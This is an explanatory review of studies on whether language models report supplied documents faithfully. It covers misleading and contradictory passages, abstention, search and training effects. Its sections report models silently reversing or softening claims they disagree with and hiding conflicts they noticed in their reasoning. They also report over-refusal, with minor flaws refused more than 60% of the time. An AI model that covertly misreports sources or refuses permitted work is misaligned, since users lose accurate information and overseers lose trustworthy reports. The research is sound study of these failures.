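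The instruction made Gemma-3 12B less faithful. Without it, the model often repeated an offensive claim accurately and added a separate note that the claim was wrong, which counted as faithful. The ban on adding knowledge, opinion or judgment also banned these notes, so the model could no longer report a claim accurately and also flag it as wrong. The notes disappeared completely from its summaries of documents about social groups, and its faithfulness on those documents fell from 87% to 61%. An instruction that asked for the document's claim first and allowed a labelled note afterwards might have avoided this, but the experiment did not include one.

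Success with summaries also did not extend to questions. Zahraei and colleagues used the same documents to ask models about the study's conclusion, telling them to answer "based solely on what this document states". GPT-4o's gap was 24 points, compared with about 4 when it wrote summaries under the faithfulness instruction. Averaged over the 19 open-weight versions, the gap on questions was about 31 points for misinformation and stereotypes but under 10 for facts and mathematics. Disagreement therefore still matters when models are told to use only the document, but the researchers did not ask the questions without that instruction, so the results don't show how much it helped.

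In another variant, the models had to extract the document's conclusion verbatim. Most open-weight models had small gaps here, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that models can still copy text from documents they disagree with. But Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the experiment.

### Changing the training instead

Companies usually turn a language model into an assistant in stages, first training it to imitate sample replies. In a common next stage, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. Zahraei and colleagues found that much of the gap appeared at this stage. In Tulu-3 70B, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On documents about misinformation and stereotypes, silent reversals rose from 6% to 47%, while visible hedging barely increased.

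The researchers' explanation is that safety training penalises models for repeating harmful claims, and that models extend this to claims they were only supposed to report. To test this, they trained their own versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. Removing the examples narrowed the gap on misinformation and stereotypes from 40.4 points to 32.9, so the examples accounted for less than a fifth of the gap even on the subjects where they should matter most. On facts and mathematics, removing them widened the gap from 20.8 points to 25.0.

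A better explanation for much of the remainder may be that training rewards true statements. Zahraei and colleagues scored pairs of replies with a reward model, a program that rates replies for use in training. When a document contained a false version of an ordinary fact, the reward model scored the reply that was unfaithful to the document higher in 77% of pairs. This scoring helps people who ask a model general questions but works against those who want to know what a document says.

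Next, Zahraei and colleagues altered the preference pairs so that a faithful summary of a disagreeing document was always the better reply, and repeated the second stage of Tulu-3 8B's training with 1,119 such pairs. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The share of disagreeing documents that the model reported faithfully rose from 74% to 87%, whereas giving the original model the faithfulness instruction raised it only to 76%. They did not measure whether retraining also made the model less safe or less capable.

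Training can also make a model rely less on documents while its ordinary test scores improve. Xu and colleagues studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a small model writes answers and learns from a larger model's word-by-word predictions. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%, but lowered its accuracy on papers with the decisive fact changed from 44.5% to 39.2%. When the model had answered a question correctly from the original paper, it gave the same answer for the changed paper 20.1% of the time before training and 35.8% after.

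The increase was about 5 points where the model had only a weak prior preference for the original answer, and about 20 where the preference was strongest. When the evidence was deleted, the model correctly abstained 14% of the time, down from 22%. Tests using only unaltered papers would have shown an improvement.

Xu and colleagues repaired part of the damage by training the model on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question. It then kept the old answer 25.9% of the time and still scored 51.9% on the original papers. A user who uploads a revised contract needs the model to change its answer when the text changes, but has no way of knowing how the model's maker trained it.

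### Should a model repeat a dangerous falsehood?

A serious objection is that some of these departures should not count as failures. A parent who uploads an article recommending that infants sleep on their stomachs could be worse off with a faithful summary than with a refusal. On this view, a model is right to decline to pass on the advice without flagging it.

Zahraei and colleagues answer by distinguishing between reporting a source and advising a person. They say the model should intervene if someone asks whether to drink bleach, but if someone asks what a document claims, it should report the claim and may add a separate warning. They object to covertly rewriting the document because the reader then can't judge the source. This is a good argument against silent reversal, which protects the parent from the advice only by hiding that the article is dangerous. It is weaker against open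 refusals and corrections, which their measure also counts as failures.

Some questions can be requests for either advice or a report of the document's contents. The tenant's question about when she must move out would be a request for advice, but her instruction makes it a request for a report. A reply that gives the agreement's end date and separately notes that the law has changed would serve both purposes. A strict ban on outside knowledge rules out that note, just as it ruled out Gemma's disclaimers.

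The models' behaviour can also be defended because Zahraei and colleagues wrote the documents to provoke conflict, attributing false claims to large studies that never took place. Claude was right when it described such a document as fabricated. The scoring rules treat writing "the document claims" instead of "a study confirmed" as unfaithful hedging, but a careful human assistant might do the same.

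To see whether the problem exists outside their templates, Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, the models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts. Zahraei and colleagues call this a lower bound on how often disagreement distorts a summary, but they didn't compare these posts with similar accurate ones. Models may hedge about any informal post by a stranger, in which case the figure would be too high.

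In most of the failures, the model softened the post's claim. Across 4,592 responses, including some in which the models reasoned first, only two stated the opposite of the post without saying so. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models softened the posts' claims instead of reversing them because the posts were less forceful than the invented studies. A lease or a signed letter is as firm in tone as those studies but is seldom about vaccines or race, so how often a model would change one without saying so can't be inferred from either set of documents.

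## What happens when the documents are wrong or contradictory?

A model that never silently overrides a document can still mislead its user, for example by repeating the outdated end date in the tenant's agreement. Context-only and abstention instructions direct the model to check whether the text supports an answer, but not whether the text is correct.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG to test missing and false evidence separately. It has 1,000 questions. Half come from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, and half from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

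- **Supportive:** all five passages support the right answer, with repeats where a question has only one or two such passages.
- **Degraded:** three supporting passages and two that look relevant but lack the answer.
- **Missing:** five passages that look relevant but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, among four that lack the answer.

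In one misleading passage, the date of Mount Etna's last eruption changed from 16 March 2017 to 16 March 1997. A program made these swaps and found a usable one for 532 of the questions. Setiawan checked 200 by hand and judged 13% broken, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with the Samuel Adams Brewery as Indonesia's opponent. Leaving out the broken swaps made the main result slightly stronger.

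The three models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and can run on a home computer. Setiawan tried five policies on each. Three were prompts, and the other two added a second step that compared the passages, or the answer drawn from them, with what the model generated from memory.

The table averages results over the three models and two question sets. The figures for missing evidence are calculated from the separate results. The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the second policy, so the second policy scores zero there by definition.

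| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Also abstain if they don't contain enough | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Also reason first about whether they do | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare the answer with one from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
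| Compare the passages with the answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the explicit abstention instruction, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the time when it was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Having the models reason before answering made little difference, which makes sense because the prompt told them to consider whether the passages contained enough information, and a false passage contains enough to produce an answer.

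The average combines very different results for the two sets of questions. Under the abstention instruction, the models answered 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, which makes the error easier to notice. A simpler explanation is that HotpotQA questions need two supporting passages and the misleading versions included only one, so declining was often right. The Natural Questions result is therefore better evidence of how these models respond to a false passage that seems to answer the question.

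Every prompt also required the model to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", even the prompt that was supposed to give no hint about abstaining. Ling and colleagues found that having such an option can make models decline. This may be why most of the models declined nearly every question with missing evidence, even when the prompt didn't tell them to. A user who types "use only these documents" into a chat window provides no such field, so the first row of the table probably makes a bare context-only instruction look safer than it is.

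### Is a faithful answer a failure?

Every prompt with passages included an instruction to use only those passages. If the passage dates Etna's last eruption to 1997, a model that answers "1997" has followed that instruction. Setiawan still counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, including the occasional true one, because the benchmark is meant to test whether models detect unreliable text.

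The results look quite different when scored by fidelity. On the misleading Natural Questions items, with the abstention instruction, the models gave the planted answer 43% of the time, declined 37%, gave another wrong answer 18% and gave the true answer about 1%. Setiawan's scoring counts the 37% as successes, but a user who wanted to know what the passage states would count the 43% as successes and the 37% as over-abstention. The other wrong answers are failures either way, although some may be shortened forms of the planted name that the scoring did not recognise.

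The models also had little stored information to check the passages against. Without any passages, they answered only 12% of these questions correctly. A model without the date of Etna's last eruption has no basis for rejecting a fluent sentence that gives one, and a person who didn't know the date would accept it too.

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) scores each answer by what the user asked for, which is a fairer method. The study gave five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters the same questions and false passages under each of two instructions. One was to answer strictly from the passage. The other was to prefer the factually correct answer, with a warning that the passage might be misleading.

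Under the strict instruction, the models gave the passage's false answer about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and three sets of questions. Under the sceptical instruction, they still gave it 57.9% of the time and gave the true answer only 25.8% of the time. The models could often answer correctly without the passage. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, answered 92.8% of one set correctly with no passage, but only 36.0% when given the false passage and the sceptical instruction. Users can therefore change how much a model relies on a document by instructing it, but telling it to be sceptical works less well than telling it to follow the document.

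### Checking a document against the model's memory

A more forceful approach is to ask the model twice, once with the documents and once without, and withhold the answer if the two disagree. Setiawan's fourth policy does this by comparing the words of the two answers. If the model has no answer from memory, or reports low confidence in it, the policy keeps the answer from the passages. The fifth policy replaces the word comparison with an entailment checker, a separate model that judges whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

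Both checks cut answers to misleading questions to about 14%, but when the passages were right, the first check declined half of the questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, and the second declined 31%. The second check also missed errors when the model's memory matched the false passage.

Setiawan traced much of this loss to the models' poor memory. In a follow-up with Llama on Natural Questions, the entailment checker compared the passages with the true answer instead of the model's own. The share of correct answers lost to the check fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the rate of answers to misleading questions barely changed (7.4% to 6.9%). The check therefore works well when the true answer is already known. Setiawan offers both checks as diagnostic tools, not for deployment.

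Both checks would suit the tenant even less than the benchmark suggests. If she asked about the notice period in her landlord's letter, either check could detect a conflict with the general rule and withhold a true answer. A check against general knowledge is most likely to block true answers where a personal document departs from the general rule, which is also where the document matters most.

### When the documents contradict each other

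A model can find a contradiction between two documents without any outside knowledge, so a context-only instruction doesn't stop it from reporting one. Suppose the tenant uploads her agreement, which requires one month's notice, and the letter, which says three weeks, and asks how much notice she must give. Both figures are grounded in her documents. A good answer would give both and point out that the letter changes the agreement.

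*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that many common scoring methods treat all the documents as a single source and accept a claim if any document supports it. This rewards a worse answer, because a model could report only the one-month period and get full marks. The problem is probably common in web search, since the paper cites a study in which a quarter of questions brought up contradictory evidence.

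Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models mention contradictions between documents when nobody asks about them. They inserted conflicting invented facts into two news articles written in different languages. For example, one article named John Delcroft as a band's original singer and the other named John Ashwren. They placed the two articles among others in a collection of up to 25,000 words, then asked twelve models who the singer was, or who held some other post.

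Almost every answer gave one name and left out the other. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 did so in all 2,400 trials. This is partly because the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which left no room to mention a conflict. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that sentence in a smaller set of trials, the models reported more contradictions but still missed most of them. The researchers also ran the reasoning models at the lowest effort setting.

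Asking a model to look for contradictions seems to work much better. Östling and Kurfalı cite a study by Lovering and colleagues (2025) in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when asked to look for them. The tenant might therefore do better to ask separately, "Do my documents disagree about notice?" than to hope the model mentions a disagreement when answering her first question.

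General requests for balance are less promising. Liu and colleagues gave three models contradictory web pages on 100 disputed topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. A plain prompt did not mention disagreement, a second asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules for doing so. They measured the share of claims in each report that some pages supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share was 51.3% with the plain prompt and 50.2% with the detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

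This is weak evidence that the instructions failed. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, their method splits a report into small claims. It can turn a sentence such as "one source reports X, and another reports Y" into two one-sided claims and count both against the model, even though the user wanted that sentence.

### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Thakur and colleagues borrowed the strict prompt from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests six kinds of flaw, including contradiction. The table gives an example of each.

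| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive whom the text doesn't name |
| False premise | The question concerns a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries |
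| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

Language models created the test by altering 200 questions that leading models could answer, along with the questions' documents. Each flaw came in three strengths. A competent model should answer despite the flaw at the lowest strength and refuse at the other two. Four models had to approve every altered item. A human expert checked a sample and accepted 93% of the items with a single passage and 88% of those with several documents.

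Muhamed and colleagues asked more than 30 models either to answer or to give a code for the kind of flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on single passages, at 73.0%. On several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

In these figures, a refusal counts as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, so they don't mean that the models answered more than half of the questions they should have refused. On single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it named the right flaw only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions whose flaws were minor enough that it should have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones, which is also the drawback of instructing a model to abstain.

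Models that got the reason wrong often gave missing information as the reason. This mistake may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid a false answer, but it affects what the user does next. If the tenant's model replies "your documents don't contain this" when the agreement and the letter conflict, she may look for a third document instead of asking her landlord which of the two applies.

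Giving Claude 4 Sonnet more room to reason raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test also leaves out the kind of error in GRAB-RAG, such as a fluent passage that gives the wrong date for an eruption. A careful reader can find the problem in all six of the test's cases by comparing the question with the text, but that comparison would not reveal a wrong date.

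### Conflicts that never reach the user

A model can repeat a document's error without comment even when it has recognized the error. This *silent adoption* is the reverse of silent override, and in both cases the user doesn't learn of the conflict. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) looked for silent adoption in five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

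In one study, researchers started with multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. They then added a passage that supported a wrong answer and asked the models to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the passage conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. On most sets of questions, the models chose the passage's answer more often than the correct one.

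Some models detected the conflict but did not disclose it. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in their justifications, while Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications. In every model, answers that disclosed the conflict were more likely to be correct, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes disclosed it and still chose the false answer.

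Other experiments have found a similar gap. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions about the persona to adopt. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both instructions could be satisfied, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a tiny model (0.8 billion parameters) two contradictory documents and told it to describe any disagreement before answering, which it did only 35.3% of the time. Assefa and Cho also found separate signals inside the model for which document it would follow and whether it would mention the conflict, so one can change without the other.

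Luo and colleagues also tried requests closer to ordinary work. In one, a user wants to update an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds and supplies an article that recommends the wrong procedure. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the other four models. Overall, the five models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

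That result follows partly from the method, because the same five models rated how plausible the claims were, and a model is unlikely to flag a claim it rates as plausible. It is still a problem for users, who need the most help with errors that look reasonable. The end date in the tenant's agreement is such an error, because it looks like an ordinary lease date.

Luo and colleagues used no system prompt and did not tell the models to rely only on the context, so their results show what models do by default. A strict context-only instruction might make disclosure even rarer, just as the faithfulness instruction suppressed Gemma's disclaimers.

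## Does the constraint last through long answers, repeated searches and conversation?

Most of the experiments described so far scored a model's short answer to a single question. The tenant is more likely to ask for a summary of her whole agreement, have the assistant search a folder of old letters, and keep asking questions for an hour. Each of these gives the model more chances to make claims that her documents don't support.

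### Checking a long answer

A summary can be mostly grounded and still contain an unsupported claim, so a checker usually splits it into separate claims and searches the source for support for each one. Suppose a model summarizing a tenancy agreement writes, "The tenancy ends on 1 August 2026, pets are not allowed, and the landlord must return the deposit within ten days." The agreement supports the end date and the ban on pets, but the claim about the deposit is ungrounded if no clause supports it.

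Some checkers skip the splitting and mark the unsupported words directly. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) scores one such checker on how well it finds unsupported words and how well it identifies the answers that contain them. In RAGTruth, a standard test for these checkers, people marked the unsupported passages in the answers, but the longest document has only 2,632 tokens, or a few pages. To test longer documents, the *Fast and Faithful* researchers had a language model write answers about texts of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, then planted unsupported passages in half the answers. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own.

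Small error rates add up over the claims in one answer, just as they do over many questions. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being ungrounded, a summary with 30 claims has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one ungrounded claim.

The errors are probably not independent, since a model that misreads one clause may get several claims wrong. At an error rate of 2% per claim, a 30-claim summary contains 0.6 ungrounded claims on average. If these always came in groups of three, at most 20% of summaries would be affected, but each of those would contain at least three ungrounded claims. Asking 30 separate questions instead of requesting a summary would reduce the number of errors only if the model made fewer per claim, but short answers are easier to check.

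### Long answers under a context-only instruction

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a test of this situation with 1,719 examples. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document, such as "Do not use any external knowledge or resources." The documents come from fields such as law, medicine and finance.

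*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as long answers that are accurate to the document and do what the user asked. The second requirement matters because a model can avoid ungrounded claims by saying almost nothing. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports but which doesn't help the user. The scoring therefore counts evasive answers as failures.

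Two language models act as judges, and a single ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. Of the 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and o4-mini 29.3%. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points below GPT-5.

Taken at face value, these scores mean that the best model failed on a quarter of its long answers even though it was instructed to use only the document. The error rate per claim could still be low. If each answer had 30 claims and errors were independent, a 1% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about a quarter of answers.

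But the judges make many mistakes. The researchers compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. From these totals, one can calculate how many answers in each group a judge got wrong. The table includes the three judges from the original version of the test, with the original judging prompt.

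| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 10 | 3 |

The final score averages the two current judges. If they made errors at these rates on every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to the maximum. A model whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, below this minimum, so either the judges' error rates differ from model to model or o3 lost many points for evasive answers. There is no reliable way to convert the scores into true rates of grounded answers. They do show that models differ a great deal under the same instruction, since judging errors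 are unlikely to explain the large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

The original judges missed most of the ungrounded answers, so comparing later scores with those from December 2024, when the best model reached 83.6%, doesn't show that models have become worse. The scores also don't measure how much the instruction helps, because every example includes it. The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed mathematics or logical reasoning, so they would have left out the tenant's question about the last day to give notice, even though models follow documents less reliably when they have to reason from them.

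### When the model can search again

Many assistants can search a collection more than once. If a search for "boiler" finds nothing useful, the model can try "heating" or "repairs". This should help it find answers the first search missed, but it also brings in more text that only resembles an answer.

Thakur and colleagues compared three setups on their *Minecraft* questions, using 40 combinations of model and settings. The models received either no passages, five passages from one search, or the same five passages with the option of up to two more searches if they judged the passages insufficient. The table gives averages, with premise denials (replies that the item in the question does not exist) counted separately from abstentions.

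| | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise of unanswerable questions | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The first search helped with both kinds of question. Allowing more searches after that lowered correct abstention by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. Abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations and rose significantly in none. Roughly a third of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and most of the others became attempts to answer.

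In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, after one search. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An assistant searching the tenant's folder could make the same error by answering the boiler question from a letter in which the landlord agreed to repair the washing machine.

If answering a question that has no answer in the collection is as bad as losing a correct answer, repeated search was worth using only if fewer than about 7% of questions were unanswerable. That threshold depends on how good the first search is. In this test, the first search found the source passage for most of the answerable questions, so searching again could add little. It could recover many more answers in a disorganised folder where the first search often fails.

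It also isn't clear that the repetition itself caused the harm. Models abstained less often when a single search returned ten passages instead of five. All 12 models tested also abstained less often when the system rewrote the query and reordered the results by relevance, two common ways of improving a search. Any change that gives the model more plausible text may have a similar effect. The loss might be smaller under a context-only instruction, which these runs did not include.

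### Why more text can make abstention harder

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that even the first search can make a model less likely to abstain. They selected 1,188 questions from existing sets, half of them answerable. The rest were about the unknown future, rested on false premises or left out necessary information, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. With search, the average accuracy of nine models rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

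Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, so searching did only slight harm to most models.

The two sets of questions differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the large benefit that Thakur and colleagues found from one search. A question about copper horse armour looks answerable until a search returns a list of armours without it. A question about who will win the World Cup in 2030 looks unanswerable from the start, and a search can only add articles about favourites and predictions. The tenant's boiler question is more like the one about armour, because you can't tell from its wording that the agreement has no such clause.

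The two studies found similar effects from searching more than once. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the rate at which it correctly declined to answer kept falling.

They also sorted the search results for unanswerable questions into documents that seemed to support an answer and documents that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of the questions when the search returned only the first kind, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only the second. The two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole difference. But between 78% and 87% of the retrieved documents did not indicate that the question was unanswerable, as one would expect, because people mostly write down what they know. A lease similarly lists what the landlord and tenant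 agreed, without stating that it does not cover the boiler.

Telling models that they could abstain still worked when they had access to search. Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was a valid response to an unanswerable question. Correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Without search, the same models had averaged about 52% correct abstention, so the instruction more than made up for the drop caused by searching. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. Some models lost more accuracy than others. Llama 3.3 70B gained 17 points of abstention from the plain instruction but lost more than five points of accuracy.

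A model that searches repeatedly may also fail to read what it finds. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, placed a page containing the answer at the top of two models' first search results, where the models saw its title and a short preview. The models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of attempts. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage directly in the input, one of the models, Nemotron, still searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds in 19 of 51 attempts, and then gave no answer. The samples were small, with about 25 difficult questions per model, but a user whose assistant finds nothing after a long search can't assume that it read the relevant page.

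### Thinking for longer

Users can often switch on a feature that makes a model reason before it answers. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with this feature on and off, keeping everything else the same. When the models had no passages, reasoning reduced correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The drop was significant in eight models, and no model improved significantly. In nine models, abstentions turned into premise denials more often than denials turned into abstentions, which suggests that reasoning led some models from "I don't know this item" to "this item doesn't exist".

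With one search, correct abstention rose in five of the six older Qwen3 models and hardly changed in the sixth. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 35% to 63%. Correct abstention fell in all seven other models, although some of the drops were too small to be significant. Qwen3.5 27B went from 36% to 16%.

A model can abstain less often and still get better at telling which questions it can answer. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 74% of the unanswerable questions, down from 88% without it, but it also declined only 4% of the answerable ones, down from 21%. Its *d′*, which measures how well a model separates the two groups, rose from about 2.0 to 2.4. Gemma 4 31B got worse at separating them. Its rate of correct abstention fell by 18 percentage points with thinking, while it declined almost as many answerable questions as before.

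Xie and colleagues report that more reasoning also reduced abstention in o4-mini, but the evidence is weak. Correct abstention fell from 46.6% at the lowest reasoning setting to 45.4% at the highest, a difference of about seven questions. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, and the computation used per correct response nearly tripled.

### What came earlier in the conversation

In a chat, the model reads the earlier messages along with the new question, and these can include its own mistakes. Suppose the tenant asks who pays for boiler repairs before she uploads the agreement, and the model tells her that she does. She then uploads it and asks again. The agreement has no boiler clause, but the model could repeat its earlier answer because that answer is in the conversation.

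Pagadala and colleagues tested this situation with four open-weight models. They first asked the models difficult research questions without any documents and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked each question again with a set of passages, sometimes after placing the model's wrong answer in the conversation. The wrong answer appeared either as a confident earlier reply from the model ("The answer is ...") or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. Some sets of passages contained the right answer, while others covered the same topic without it.

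When the passages lacked the answer, the confident earlier reply made models abstain less. Gemma's abstention rate fell from about 71% to 39%, and gpt-oss's fell by 7 points. Gemma had abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. After the confident reply, it repeated that reply's wrong answer on 160 of them.

An insistent user had the opposite effect on two of the models, raising abstention by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5. Gemma hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never abstained under any condition. The insistent message asked for confirmation, so a model could reply that it couldn't confirm the claim. The researchers counted this as abstention, so the increases don't show that arguing with a model makes it more careful. The message also differed from the earlier reply in both speaker and wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of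 pressure from the effect of the request.

When the passages did contain the answer, a confident earlier reply changed the accuracy of three of the four models by no more than about two points. Accuracy for the fourth, Nemotron, fell from 73% to 57%, and to 40% when the user insisted. With the insistent user, gpt-oss fell from 95% to 82%, mostly because it needlessly abstained or gave some other wrong answer, and less often because it agreed with the user.

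For most of these models, then, an earlier mistake does the most harm when the documents don't settle the question, which is also when an abstention instruction is supposed to help. The condition with the same passages but no earlier answer is in effect a fresh conversation, so if the tenant has already asked the model about the subject, she has a reason to start a new chat after uploading her agreement. The effect may be smaller for everyday questions, because each model was tested on questions it had got wrong from memory.

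Earlier questions can affect whether a model abstains later, even if it answered them correctly. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns, always ending with the same questions. When all the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to abstain from an unanswerable final one. When they were all unanswerable, its abstention stayed stable or improved slightly. A tenant who has asked eight questions about clauses in the lease may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer to a ninth about the boiler, which the lease doesn't cover. This result comes from one older model, and the questions were unanswerable in general, not just from a particular document.

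Pagadala and colleagues varied an earlier answer, and Xie and colleagues varied earlier questions. Both found that previous turns can change whether a model abstains. Neither tested whether an instruction becomes less effective as a conversation grows, but their results make it risky to assume that "use only my agreement", typed at the start, has the same effect an hour later. The tenant can repeat it in a few words when asking an important question.

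### Right once and right every time

A model given the same documents and instruction may comply on one try and not on the next, even in a new conversation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each one repeatedly.

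The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question. These five models succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so their failures did not come from a complete inability to do the task. In the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

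Kelly and colleagues did not test whether models keep to supplied documents, so the 86% figure doesn't apply to the tenant's agreement. They also built the test from questions that at least one leading model had failed at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for a typed lease. The most relevant part is a set of 52 questions with strict prohibitions or formatting rules that require the model to suppress what it would naturally write. A context-only instruction requires the same restraint, but the model must also recognise which facts came from the document.

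## Do models trained to abstain do better than models told to?

An instruction has to work against the habits a model learned in training, and it has to do so in every conversation. *Abstention training* changes those habits by adjusting the model's weights, so that the model learns when to decline and the tenant would not have to ask. However, most of the model's other training rewards answering, which works against abstention training.

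### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam, who may gain a point by guessing but get nothing for a blank answer. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random.

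Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but that answer could still score below a partly invented one. Access to documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

Benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers train their models to score well on them. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the guessing comes from this pressure. Experiments on training itself, where developers often reward right answers in the same all-or-nothing way as benchmarks do, provide better evidence.

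### The break-even point

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*k*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is more than 0, the value of abstaining, only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

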